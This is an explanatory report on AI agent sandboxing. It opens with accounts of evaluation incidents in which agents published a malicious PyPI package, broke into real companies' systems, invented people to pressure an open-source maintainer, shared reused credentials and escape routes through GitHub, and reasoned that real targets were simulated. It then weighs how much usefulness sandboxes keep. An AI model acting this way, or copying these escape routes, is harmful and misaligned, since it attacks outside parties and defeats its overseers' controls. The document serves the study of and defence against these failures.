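Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public server for Python packages. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the agent used credentials from that system to get into the company's database. In another case, an internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. In a separate case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

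By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusions. In a similar accident at Irregular, an OpenAI model broke into a real website because the site's name matched that of a fictional target (OpenAI, 2026).

Anthropic at first considered its incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the model, largely because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. By September, it had changed its mind. Its researchers restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points and edited the evidence the model saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but had little effect on what it did. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever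 way lets it continue.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave its agents internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models, from the first test in late July to July 28, when the institute noticed unusual traffic and stopped the tests within about an hour. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or systems outside the exercise. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

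In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

These agents never tried to break out of their sandbox or attack the institute's own systems, because the permitted connection was enough. That connection also let them cooperate. One agent left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub token that another company's agent had left in public. Much like OpenAI's package server, GitHub had become a service shared by sandboxes that were supposed to be separate.

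The institute and Anthropic have since studied why Mythos 5 behaved this way. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation. The model often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar results, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

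### How the testers changed their methods

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic now asks outside testers to block internet access by default and verify that it is blocked before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test, and to confirm that each task has a solution.

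Anthropic also recommends writing "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone misconfigures the sandbox, the instruction still applies, whereas the claim about access becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat real websites as fake. The recommended wording is worth using in ordinary coding work because it takes no extra work, although a model may still ignore it.

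Anthropic added a classifier internally that looks for attempts to escape or unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also checked recent internal evaluations and found no agent that had broken out of its sandbox to reach outside systems. It did find that models had used various misconfigurations, but none of these had compromised anything outside the sandbox.

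UK AISI is adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a test, and testers must now justify internet access each time. In October, UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) held that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

### Three causes with different remedies

The incidents combine a way out with an agent that kept looking for one:

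| Incident | Why outside systems were reachable | Why the agent went on |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Flaws in a shared package server | Its task seemed impossible, and it expected the scorer to reject a calculated flag |
| NanoGPT | A flaw in the sandbox | The contest's instructions asked for a pull request |
| Irregular's tests | A wrong configuration | It often couldn't reach the practice target, and treated real systems as part of the exercise |
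| UK AISI's tests | The testers allowed it | The task was hard, and sometimes seemed impossible within the rules |

A boundary can fail because of a defect in software the operator trusted. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the flaws in the package server were previously unknown. The name-lookup leak in OpenAI's training sandbox was a similar gap. Patches fix only known flaws, so a second control that doesn't depend on the first is better protection.

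In a misconfigured sandbox, the software works but isn't set up the way everyone believes. This is easier to prevent than a flaw in the software, because an operator can test the sandbox by trying to reach a forbidden address from inside it before giving the agent any work. Anthropic says its incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

Persistence makes both kinds of mistake more dangerous. Suppose each attempt to get out has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, independent of the others. An agent that tries once will almost certainly stay inside, but one that tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting out. If it can post the route to a message board, every other agent that reads the board can use it too. An unchanged sandbox that held earlier models for years may therefore fail quickly with a more persistent one.

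Operators can't simply remove persistence, because it also makes an agent useful. When the tests fail after our upgrade, the developer wants the agent to keep looking for the cause. The agent should stop when the only remaining options are outside its permissions. Giving agents solvable tasks would help, but in some of UK AISI's runs the agent overstepped even though it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended.

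An experiment by Anthropic supports the idea that training contributes to the problem. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training environments in which earlier models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less.

### What carries over to coding products

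The evaluations differed from everyday coding in ways that made trouble more likely. Agents had instructions to attack something, some had far more time to reason than OpenAI's products allow, and some of the tasks had never been solved. OpenAI also ran ExploitGym without Auto-review, the system prompts and harness of its products, or the classifiers that block dangerous requests.

OpenAI tested how often a model compromises infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym. With a production harness and system prompt, the rate can fall by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI attributes this drop to the ChatGPT set-up in one part of its report and to Codex in another, where it calls the experiments preliminary. A reduction of roughly this size would still mean that the instructions and software around a model strongly affect its behaviour.

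A hundredfold fall wouldn't make the behaviour negligible at scale. If agents had compromised infrastructure in 10% of runs before, they would still do so in 100 of every 100,000 runs. The 10% is illustrative, and ordinary coding tasks presumably start from a much lower rate than an evaluation that asks for attacks.

OpenAI also tested Auto-review on recorded runs and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. In Codex, however, Auto-review reviews only requests to cross the sandbox boundary, and an agent that leaves messages on an approved package server may never need to make one.

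Anthropic ran similar checks on its three main incidents. The cyber classifiers in Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and auto mode's classifier would have blocked two. New monitors that read the model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing was real. This result supports auto mode's practice of hiding the agent's explanations from its classifier.

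Newer models also behave better, though not reliably. In a simulated version of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic designed the scenario to provoke such actions and considers them unlikely in ordinary use. UK AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

The NanoGPT case is closer to what a coding customer might see, since the model was doing legitimate research and the forbidden action was an ordinary pull request. The first notes on OpenAI's package server also came from agents that were missing a file, a common problem in coding. Neither case involved a finished product with its usual safeguards, but the agents in both acted without being told to attack anything.

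The weaknesses in the environments carry over from tests to ordinary jobs more directly than the models' behaviour does. A shared cache connects two sandboxes whether the agents inside are taking a hacking test or upgrading a package, and a wrong network setting exposes the same systems in both cases. In our dependency job, the agent is most likely to work against the boundary when it can't finish the task, for example because the server doesn't have the package version it needs. The developer can tell the agent to stop and report the problem, while the operator makes sure that an agent that keeps trying can't reach anything else.

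## How much usefulness remains

When an operator closes a route to a stray agent, an agent doing its job loses that route too. How much this costs depends on what the team would have used instead of a sandbox. There are three common alternatives, and people often quote a result about one of them as if it applied to the others:

| Alternative to the sandbox | What the sandbox changes | What to measure |
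|---|---|---|
| Full access with approvals | The agent stops less often to ask a person | Stops per job |
| Unsupervised full access | The agent loses some of the network, credentials and outside systems | Jobs completed |
| A narrow interface | The agent gains a general-purpose computer | Jobs completed |

### Fewer stops than with approvals

The best-known figures on sandboxes measure interruptions. Sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal testing, according to *claude code sandboxing*, an unofficial summary. Cursor's sandboxed local agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, according to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Cursor enhances agent security with sandboxing on macOS, Linux, Windows* (2026).

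Cursor's figure may be smaller because its sandbox had fewer prompts left to remove, not because the sandbox is worse. Claude Code originally asked before every shell command, whereas Cursor already let users list commands that could run without approval. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* explains that some of these lists had become too broad. They included `zsh`, which can run any other command, and `find`, which looks harmless but can delete files.

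If a job would normally stop 20 times for approval, an 84% cut leaves about three stops and a 40% cut leaves 12. Either cut saves time for a developer at a desk, but neither lets the job finish unattended overnight. That requires an agent that very rarely stops, which is why vendors add automated reviewers such as OpenAI's Auto-review.

These figures don't show whether the agent completes more jobs or fewer. An agent with unsupervised full access never stops to ask for permission, so it would score better on this measure than every sandboxed agent. An agent that gives up as soon as the sandbox blocks a download would also score well.

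### A measure of retained usefulness

To compare a sandbox with unsupervised full access, a team needs to know which jobs the agent can still complete. This depends mainly on what the jobs need from outside:

| Kind of task | Example | What the sandbox must allow |
|---|---|---|
| Repository only | Fix a failing test with the packages already installed | A connection to the model, if the harness runs inside |
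| Packages and documentation | Upgrade a package and read its migration guide | Package servers and documentation sites |
| Live systems | Check the upgrade against a running database | A connection and a limited credential |
| Accounts and people | Email a customer about the change | A staged write, or a person who sends the message |

The team can give each kind of task a weight *w*, which is its share of the value of the team's work. If *s* is the agent's success rate in the sandbox and *f* is its success rate with full access, then:

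retained usefulness = (sum of *w* × *s*) ÷ (sum of *w* × *f*)

Here is an example with invented numbers, which treats live systems, accounts and people as one group:

| Kind of task | Weight | Success in the sandbox | Success with full access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository only | 70% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Packages and documentation | 20% | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Live systems, accounts and people | 10% | 0 | 0.4 |

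The sandbox total is 0.42 + 0.06 + 0 = 0.48, and the full-access total is 0.42 + 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.56. The sandboxed agent therefore keeps about 86% of its usefulness (0.48 ÷ 0.56).

How much usefulness remains depends on the weights as well as the sandbox. With the same success rates, an operations team with weights of 30%, 20% and 50% would keep only half of the agent's usefulness.

The formula can also show which restriction to loosen first. In the original example, a better allowlist that raised success on package tasks from 0.3 to 0.5 would bring the total to 0.52, or about 93%. Giving the agent everything it needs for live systems and accounts would bring the same gain, but with far more risk.

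The formula counts a job as either done or not done, even though an agent that prepares a database change for a person to run still saves that person time. It also ignores the cost of running the agent and any harm the agent does, so a high score isn't a reason to choose full access.

### Work inside the repository

Agents can fix most ordinary bugs without general network access. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from public projects. They tested Claude Opus 5.5 behind a proxy that blocked every connection except the one to the model. In Claude Code, it fixed 422 of 447 easier bugs (94%) and 36 or 37 of the 45 hardest, depending on the run.

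The offline agent kept at least 94% of its usefulness on the easier bugs and at least 80% on the hardest. These are lower limits because an agent with full access can't fix more than 100% of the bugs. The true figures could be close to 100%, since full access might not have helped with the remaining bugs.

The model would probably do somewhat worse on a private project. The bugs and their fixes are public, so the model may have seen some of them in training, and each container came with the project already set up. Liu and Han also had to drop eight of the original 500 tasks because their tests call a public web service. All eight came from Requests, a library for making web requests. A project that calls many outside services would have more tests like these.

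### Why researchers switch the network off

Most coding tests use public projects, so an agent with network access can find the answers online. This makes it hard to measure the network's value by running the same agent on the same tasks with and without access.

In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix in 312 of 439 attempts, while Claude models did so in 4 of 445. Among the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts, 96% of those that fetched the fix passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. Liu and Han discarded all the web-enabled scores.

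An early version of *DoGBench* (2026), a test of how well agents write documentation, had the same problem when it let them use the internet. In 31% of runs, the agent retrieved the pull request that the task came from. In another 6%, it copied from other agents' earlier work, which it could reach because the agents shared a host.

In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rebuild existing programs and told them not to look up the source code. When four models had internet access, a panel of nine AI judges flagged cheating on 20% to 36% of tasks for three of the models and on 1% for the fourth. For those three models, the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of tasks, for example over whether reading a library's online documentation counted as cheating. Yang and colleagues decided that blocking internet access was simpler than policing how agents used it.

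If another project has already published a fix for the problem our upgrade causes, the developer would probably be glad if the agent found it, even though doing so would count as cheating on a test. Offline tests leave out this benefit. But most bugs in a private project have no published fix, so the gap between 96% and 71% would greatly overstate how much network access helps there.

### How much outside information helps

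*BeyondSWE* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tries to give agents web access without giving them the answers. It blocks the project that a task comes from, in both search results and shell commands, but leaves documentation and other projects accessible. Of its 500 tasks, 178 are dependency migrations much like our job. The new version of a package is already installed, and the agent has to adapt the old code to it.

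Most models did better with search, but the gains were small and uneven. Agents often found relevant information and then failed to turn it into a change that worked with the installed version.

Chen and colleagues also ran OpenAI's Codex, using the model GPT-5.4, with its default prompt and with a prompt that encouraged it to search:

| Kind of task | Default prompt | Search prompt |
|---|---|---|
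| Bugs that involve other repositories | 46.2% | 55.2% |
| Bugs that need scientific knowledge | 41.7% | 61.1% |
| Dependency migrations | 44.4% | 48.6% |
| Building a project from a description | 61.6% | 61.7% |

The last row gives the average share of tests passed, and the others give the share of tasks solved. Chen and colleagues changed the prompt, not the agent's access, so the table doesn't show how much a sandbox reduces performance. It does suggest that outside information matters most for specialised science, where searching helped a lot. With search, the agent solved only seven or eight more of the 178 migrations. For a job like ours, getting the package into the sandbox probably matters more than letting the agent browse the web.

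### The same tasks under tighter limits

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a direct test of a sandbox against full access. It tested 12 models, each in a coding harness, on 89 command-line tasks, with three attempts per task under each of three policies. The open policy gave the agent administrator rights, an unrestricted network and a writable file system. The ordinary-user policy removed only the administrator rights. The strict policy also limited the network to a fixed allowlist, made most of the file system read-only and further restricted the agent's privileges.

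All 12 models did worse under the strict policy than under the open one. Success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Some models mainly succeeded less often, while others kept trying, which raised their costs. Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest drop in success but cost only 21% more, while Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop and the largest rise in cost.

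Results for two of the models show where the loss occurred. The cost per solved task is the cost of running all 89 tasks once, divided by the average number solved:

| Model and harness | Open | Ordinary user | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex | 71.9%, at $0.21 per solved task | 56.6%, at $0.28 | 53.9%, at $0.32 |
| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build | 82.0%, at $0.63 per solved task | 73.0%, at $1.26 | 74.9%, at $1.85 |

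Luna kept 75% of its usefulness under the strict policy and Grok kept 91%, with every task weighted equally. Removing administrator rights caused most of the loss. Luna lost 18 points in total, 15.3 of them at that step, before the network and file limits applied. Grok lost 9 points at the same step and then recovered slightly under the strict policy, probably by chance.

Administrator rights are dangerous on a shared server, but an agent with its own disposable virtual machine can have them with much less risk to anything outside. An operator who grants them could avoid much of the loss of usefulness that Davidovich and colleagues measured. But a flaw in the virtual machine would then be more serious, because the agent would already control everything inside.

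Seven of the 89 tasks were impossible under the strict policy because they required something it forbids. The other 82 still had a permitted solution, though Davidovich and colleagues had to write a new one for 32 of them. So most of the drop in success came from agents that failed to find a permitted solution or ran out of time looking for one.

The agents also weren't told about the limits, so each blocked action looked like an ordinary error. More of their runs ended in wrong answers or timeouts, and few stopped early. A product could show a clear message such as "this site is blocked, use the package server", which might save some of that effort, though the study didn't test this.

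The original scoring also slightly exaggerated the loss. On one task, a checker rejected every solution under the strict policy. After Davidovich and colleagues fixed the checker to accept other valid solutions, 81% passed.

### Live systems and personal accounts

Even under that study's open policy, the agent worked in a cloud container and had no access to anyone's email or company database. The comparison therefore leaves out the tasks that full access should help most.

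*EverydayBench* (2026) comes a little closer, with an experiment in which Codex, using GPT-5.6 Sol, did 25 everyday tasks under four arrangements. Two were on the host computer, where the agent had either search alone or control of the computer. The other two were in a container without a browser, where it had either 15 or 50 minutes. With control of the host, the agent entered a traveller's details into an insurance quote form and changed a shop's currency partway through a price comparison. Search alone can't do this, because the answer appears only after the agent changes something on the page. The agent still scored 77.4% with search alone, but 25 tasks are too few to measure small differences between the arrangements.

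None of these experiments isolates the effect of restricting only the network for a current agent doing ordinary coding work. The loss of usefulness seems to be small for repository work and moderate for tasks that need packages or specialised knowledge. There is no good measurement for work on live systems and accounts. An agent can't do that work without a suitable connection and credential, so the loss depends on how much access the operator supplies.

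A company could run its own test, but it would need many tasks. When Liu and Han reran the same agent on the 45 hardest bugs without changing anything, typically about 13% of the outcomes changed. A test with 45 tasks would detect a real difference of 13 percentage points only about half the time, and it would take about 445 tasks to detect a difference of 5 points 80% of the time.

### What a general-purpose computer adds

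A sandbox lets an agent do more than a narrow interface does, which can help even with tasks unrelated to programming. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested LLM-in-Sandbox, a system that gives a model a container with Python, a shell, a file editor and internet access. They compared seven models from 2025 working in the container with the same models answering directly, without tools.

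One small model, Qwen3-4B, did worse in the container in four of the six subjects. The other six models usually did better:

| Subject | Average change for the six stronger models | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +8.2 points | +4.2 to +15.5 |
| Following precise instructions | +5.3 points | −11.7 to +14.4 |
| Physics | +5.1 points | +1.7 to +7.6 |
| Chemistry | +4.3 points | +0.5 to +14.4 |
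| Long documents | +2.0 points | −0.7 to +6.2 |
| Biomedicine | −0.4 points | −6.8 to +3.8 |

The computer helped in several ways. In one chemistry task, the agent had only the names of some compounds, so it installed a program that converts names into molecular structures. In another task, it had to write three sentences of exactly the same length with no words in common. It wrote a program that searched through combinations and found 363 that worked.

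Some models handled long documents better when the documents were stored as files. When Cheng and colleagues put the documents in the container instead of in the prompt, the average score across all seven models rose from 35.6% to 49.6%. The agent could search for the relevant passage without reading everything. For one model, this cut the amount of text it processed per question from about 100,000 tokens (word fragments) to 13,000. Shorter tasks usually used more tokens with the container than without it. DeepSeek's model used about 22,000 tokens per chemistry question in the container, compared with 3,600 outside it.

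A model also has to use a computer well to benefit from it. Qwen3-4B took nearly twice as many steps as the stronger models and rarely used the tools productively. Today's models are better at this, so they may gain more from a computer, although they have less room to improve on the easier questions.

The experiment shows the value of giving a model a computer, but it doesn't measure how much of that value is lost when the computer is restricted. The container had internet access, and the stronger models used outside resources in about 18% of their steps on chemistry questions. If the operator blocked the network without first installing the right programs, some of the gain in chemistry would probably disappear.

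### When a narrow interface is enough

In one coding test, Claude Opus 5 fixed almost as many bugs when it couldn't run programs. Liu and Han removed Claude Code's shell but still let the model read and edit files. It fixed 34 of the 45 hardest bugs, compared with 35 or 36 with the shell.

Without the shell, the model produced about twice as many reasoning tokens and seems to have used reasoning in place of testing. Each task cost slightly more. An agent that can't run code may be a good choice for a team that only wants small bug fixes, since it can do much less damage.

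This result is limited, though, because the evaluation included only 45 public bugs and the researchers ran each project's tests afterwards. In ordinary work, an agent without a shell couldn't run the tests itself, so it would still be a poor fit for our dependency job.

An agent with few tools can still have a broad interface. Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, limited Claude Code and Codex to a single tool and found no clear change in how many tasks they completed. But that tool runs code, so the agents could still do almost anything the machine allowed. Restricting an agent in this way can save money without making it safer.

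Other designs keep the agent's tools but restrict how it can use them. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses ordinary software to check the agent's actions against a fixed security policy. According to Davidovich and colleagues, CaMeL lowered task success by several points and used 2.8 times as many tokens. Progent, also from 2025, limits the privileges of each tool call, and it largely preserved the agent's usefulness. Both results come from older models, and current ones might more easily find permitted ways to complete a task.

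Stricter checks can also block too much. Davidovich and colleagues cite AgentDyn, a 2026 benchmark in which some defences against prompt injection stopped most attacks but prevented a lot of legitimate work. A narrow design therefore can't be judged only by how many attacks succeed, because no attack would succeed against an agent that refused to do anything.

### The work of setting up a sandbox

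A fresh sandbox lacks many of the tools on a developer's laptop, so someone has to install them. Chen and colleagues used an agent to build the environments for their tests. It started with a plain Ubuntu container and installed missing pieces until the project's existing tests would run. These often included compilers and system libraries that weren't in the project's own list of dependencies.

Chen and colleagues started with about 7,000 possible dependency migrations, but only about 1,000 qualified after they built the environments and checked that the tests gave stable results. The migrations involved past versions of projects, and some of the packages they needed had disappeared. A team with a well-maintained project should have an easier time, but it still has to repeat some of this preparation as the project changes.

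Tools can also depend on the network unexpectedly. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, downloads its search program on first use, which fails offline. In Liu and Han's tests, one model scored 11 points lower on the hardest bugs without that program, though 45 tasks are too few to rule out chance. Installing the program in advance solved the problem.

The operator can reduce preparation by letting the agent install what it needs. Cheng and colleagues used one 1.1 GB disk image for every task, whereas a collection of separate coding environments can take up 6 TB. But their approach needs network access while the agent works, so the more an operator restricts the network, the more someone has to install beforehand.

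### Blocked commands and frustrated users

Sandboxes also block commands that they should allow. In May 2026, users of Cursor's forum opened threads about failed name lookups, a search command that didn't work, a shell that wouldn't start on a new version of macOS, and network settings that seemed to have no effect. These reports show what kinds of things go wrong, but not how often.

In another thread, *Deep dive on sandbox*, a user complained that Cursor's sandbox confuses the model with failures and always ends in a request for approval. The user mostly needed the terminal for Amazon's cloud tools and integration tests, and saw the sandbox as an obstacle to both. Someone defended the feature by replying that agents also use the terminal to edit files and install things, so a mistake there can affect the whole computer.

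A sandbox without network access or credentials is least useful to people whose work depends heavily on live systems. Someone who mainly fixes bugs inside a repository would probably run into these restrictions much less often. Teams that report very different experiences of the same product may simply be doing different work.

Unclear settings add to the frustration. In *Codex with ‘unrestricted internet access’ are still hard-blocked by an internal allowlist*, a user on OpenAI's forum reported that Codex could reach common package servers but no other addresses, even with the unrestricted setting on. This is one person's account, and a set-up mistake may have caused the problem. But neither users nor agents can easily fix a failed request if they can't tell why it failed.

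Some people respond by making exceptions that defeat the purpose of the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues found a configuration file at OpenAI that always allowed one command to run outside the sandbox. The command started a second copy of Codex with the sandbox and approvals turned off.
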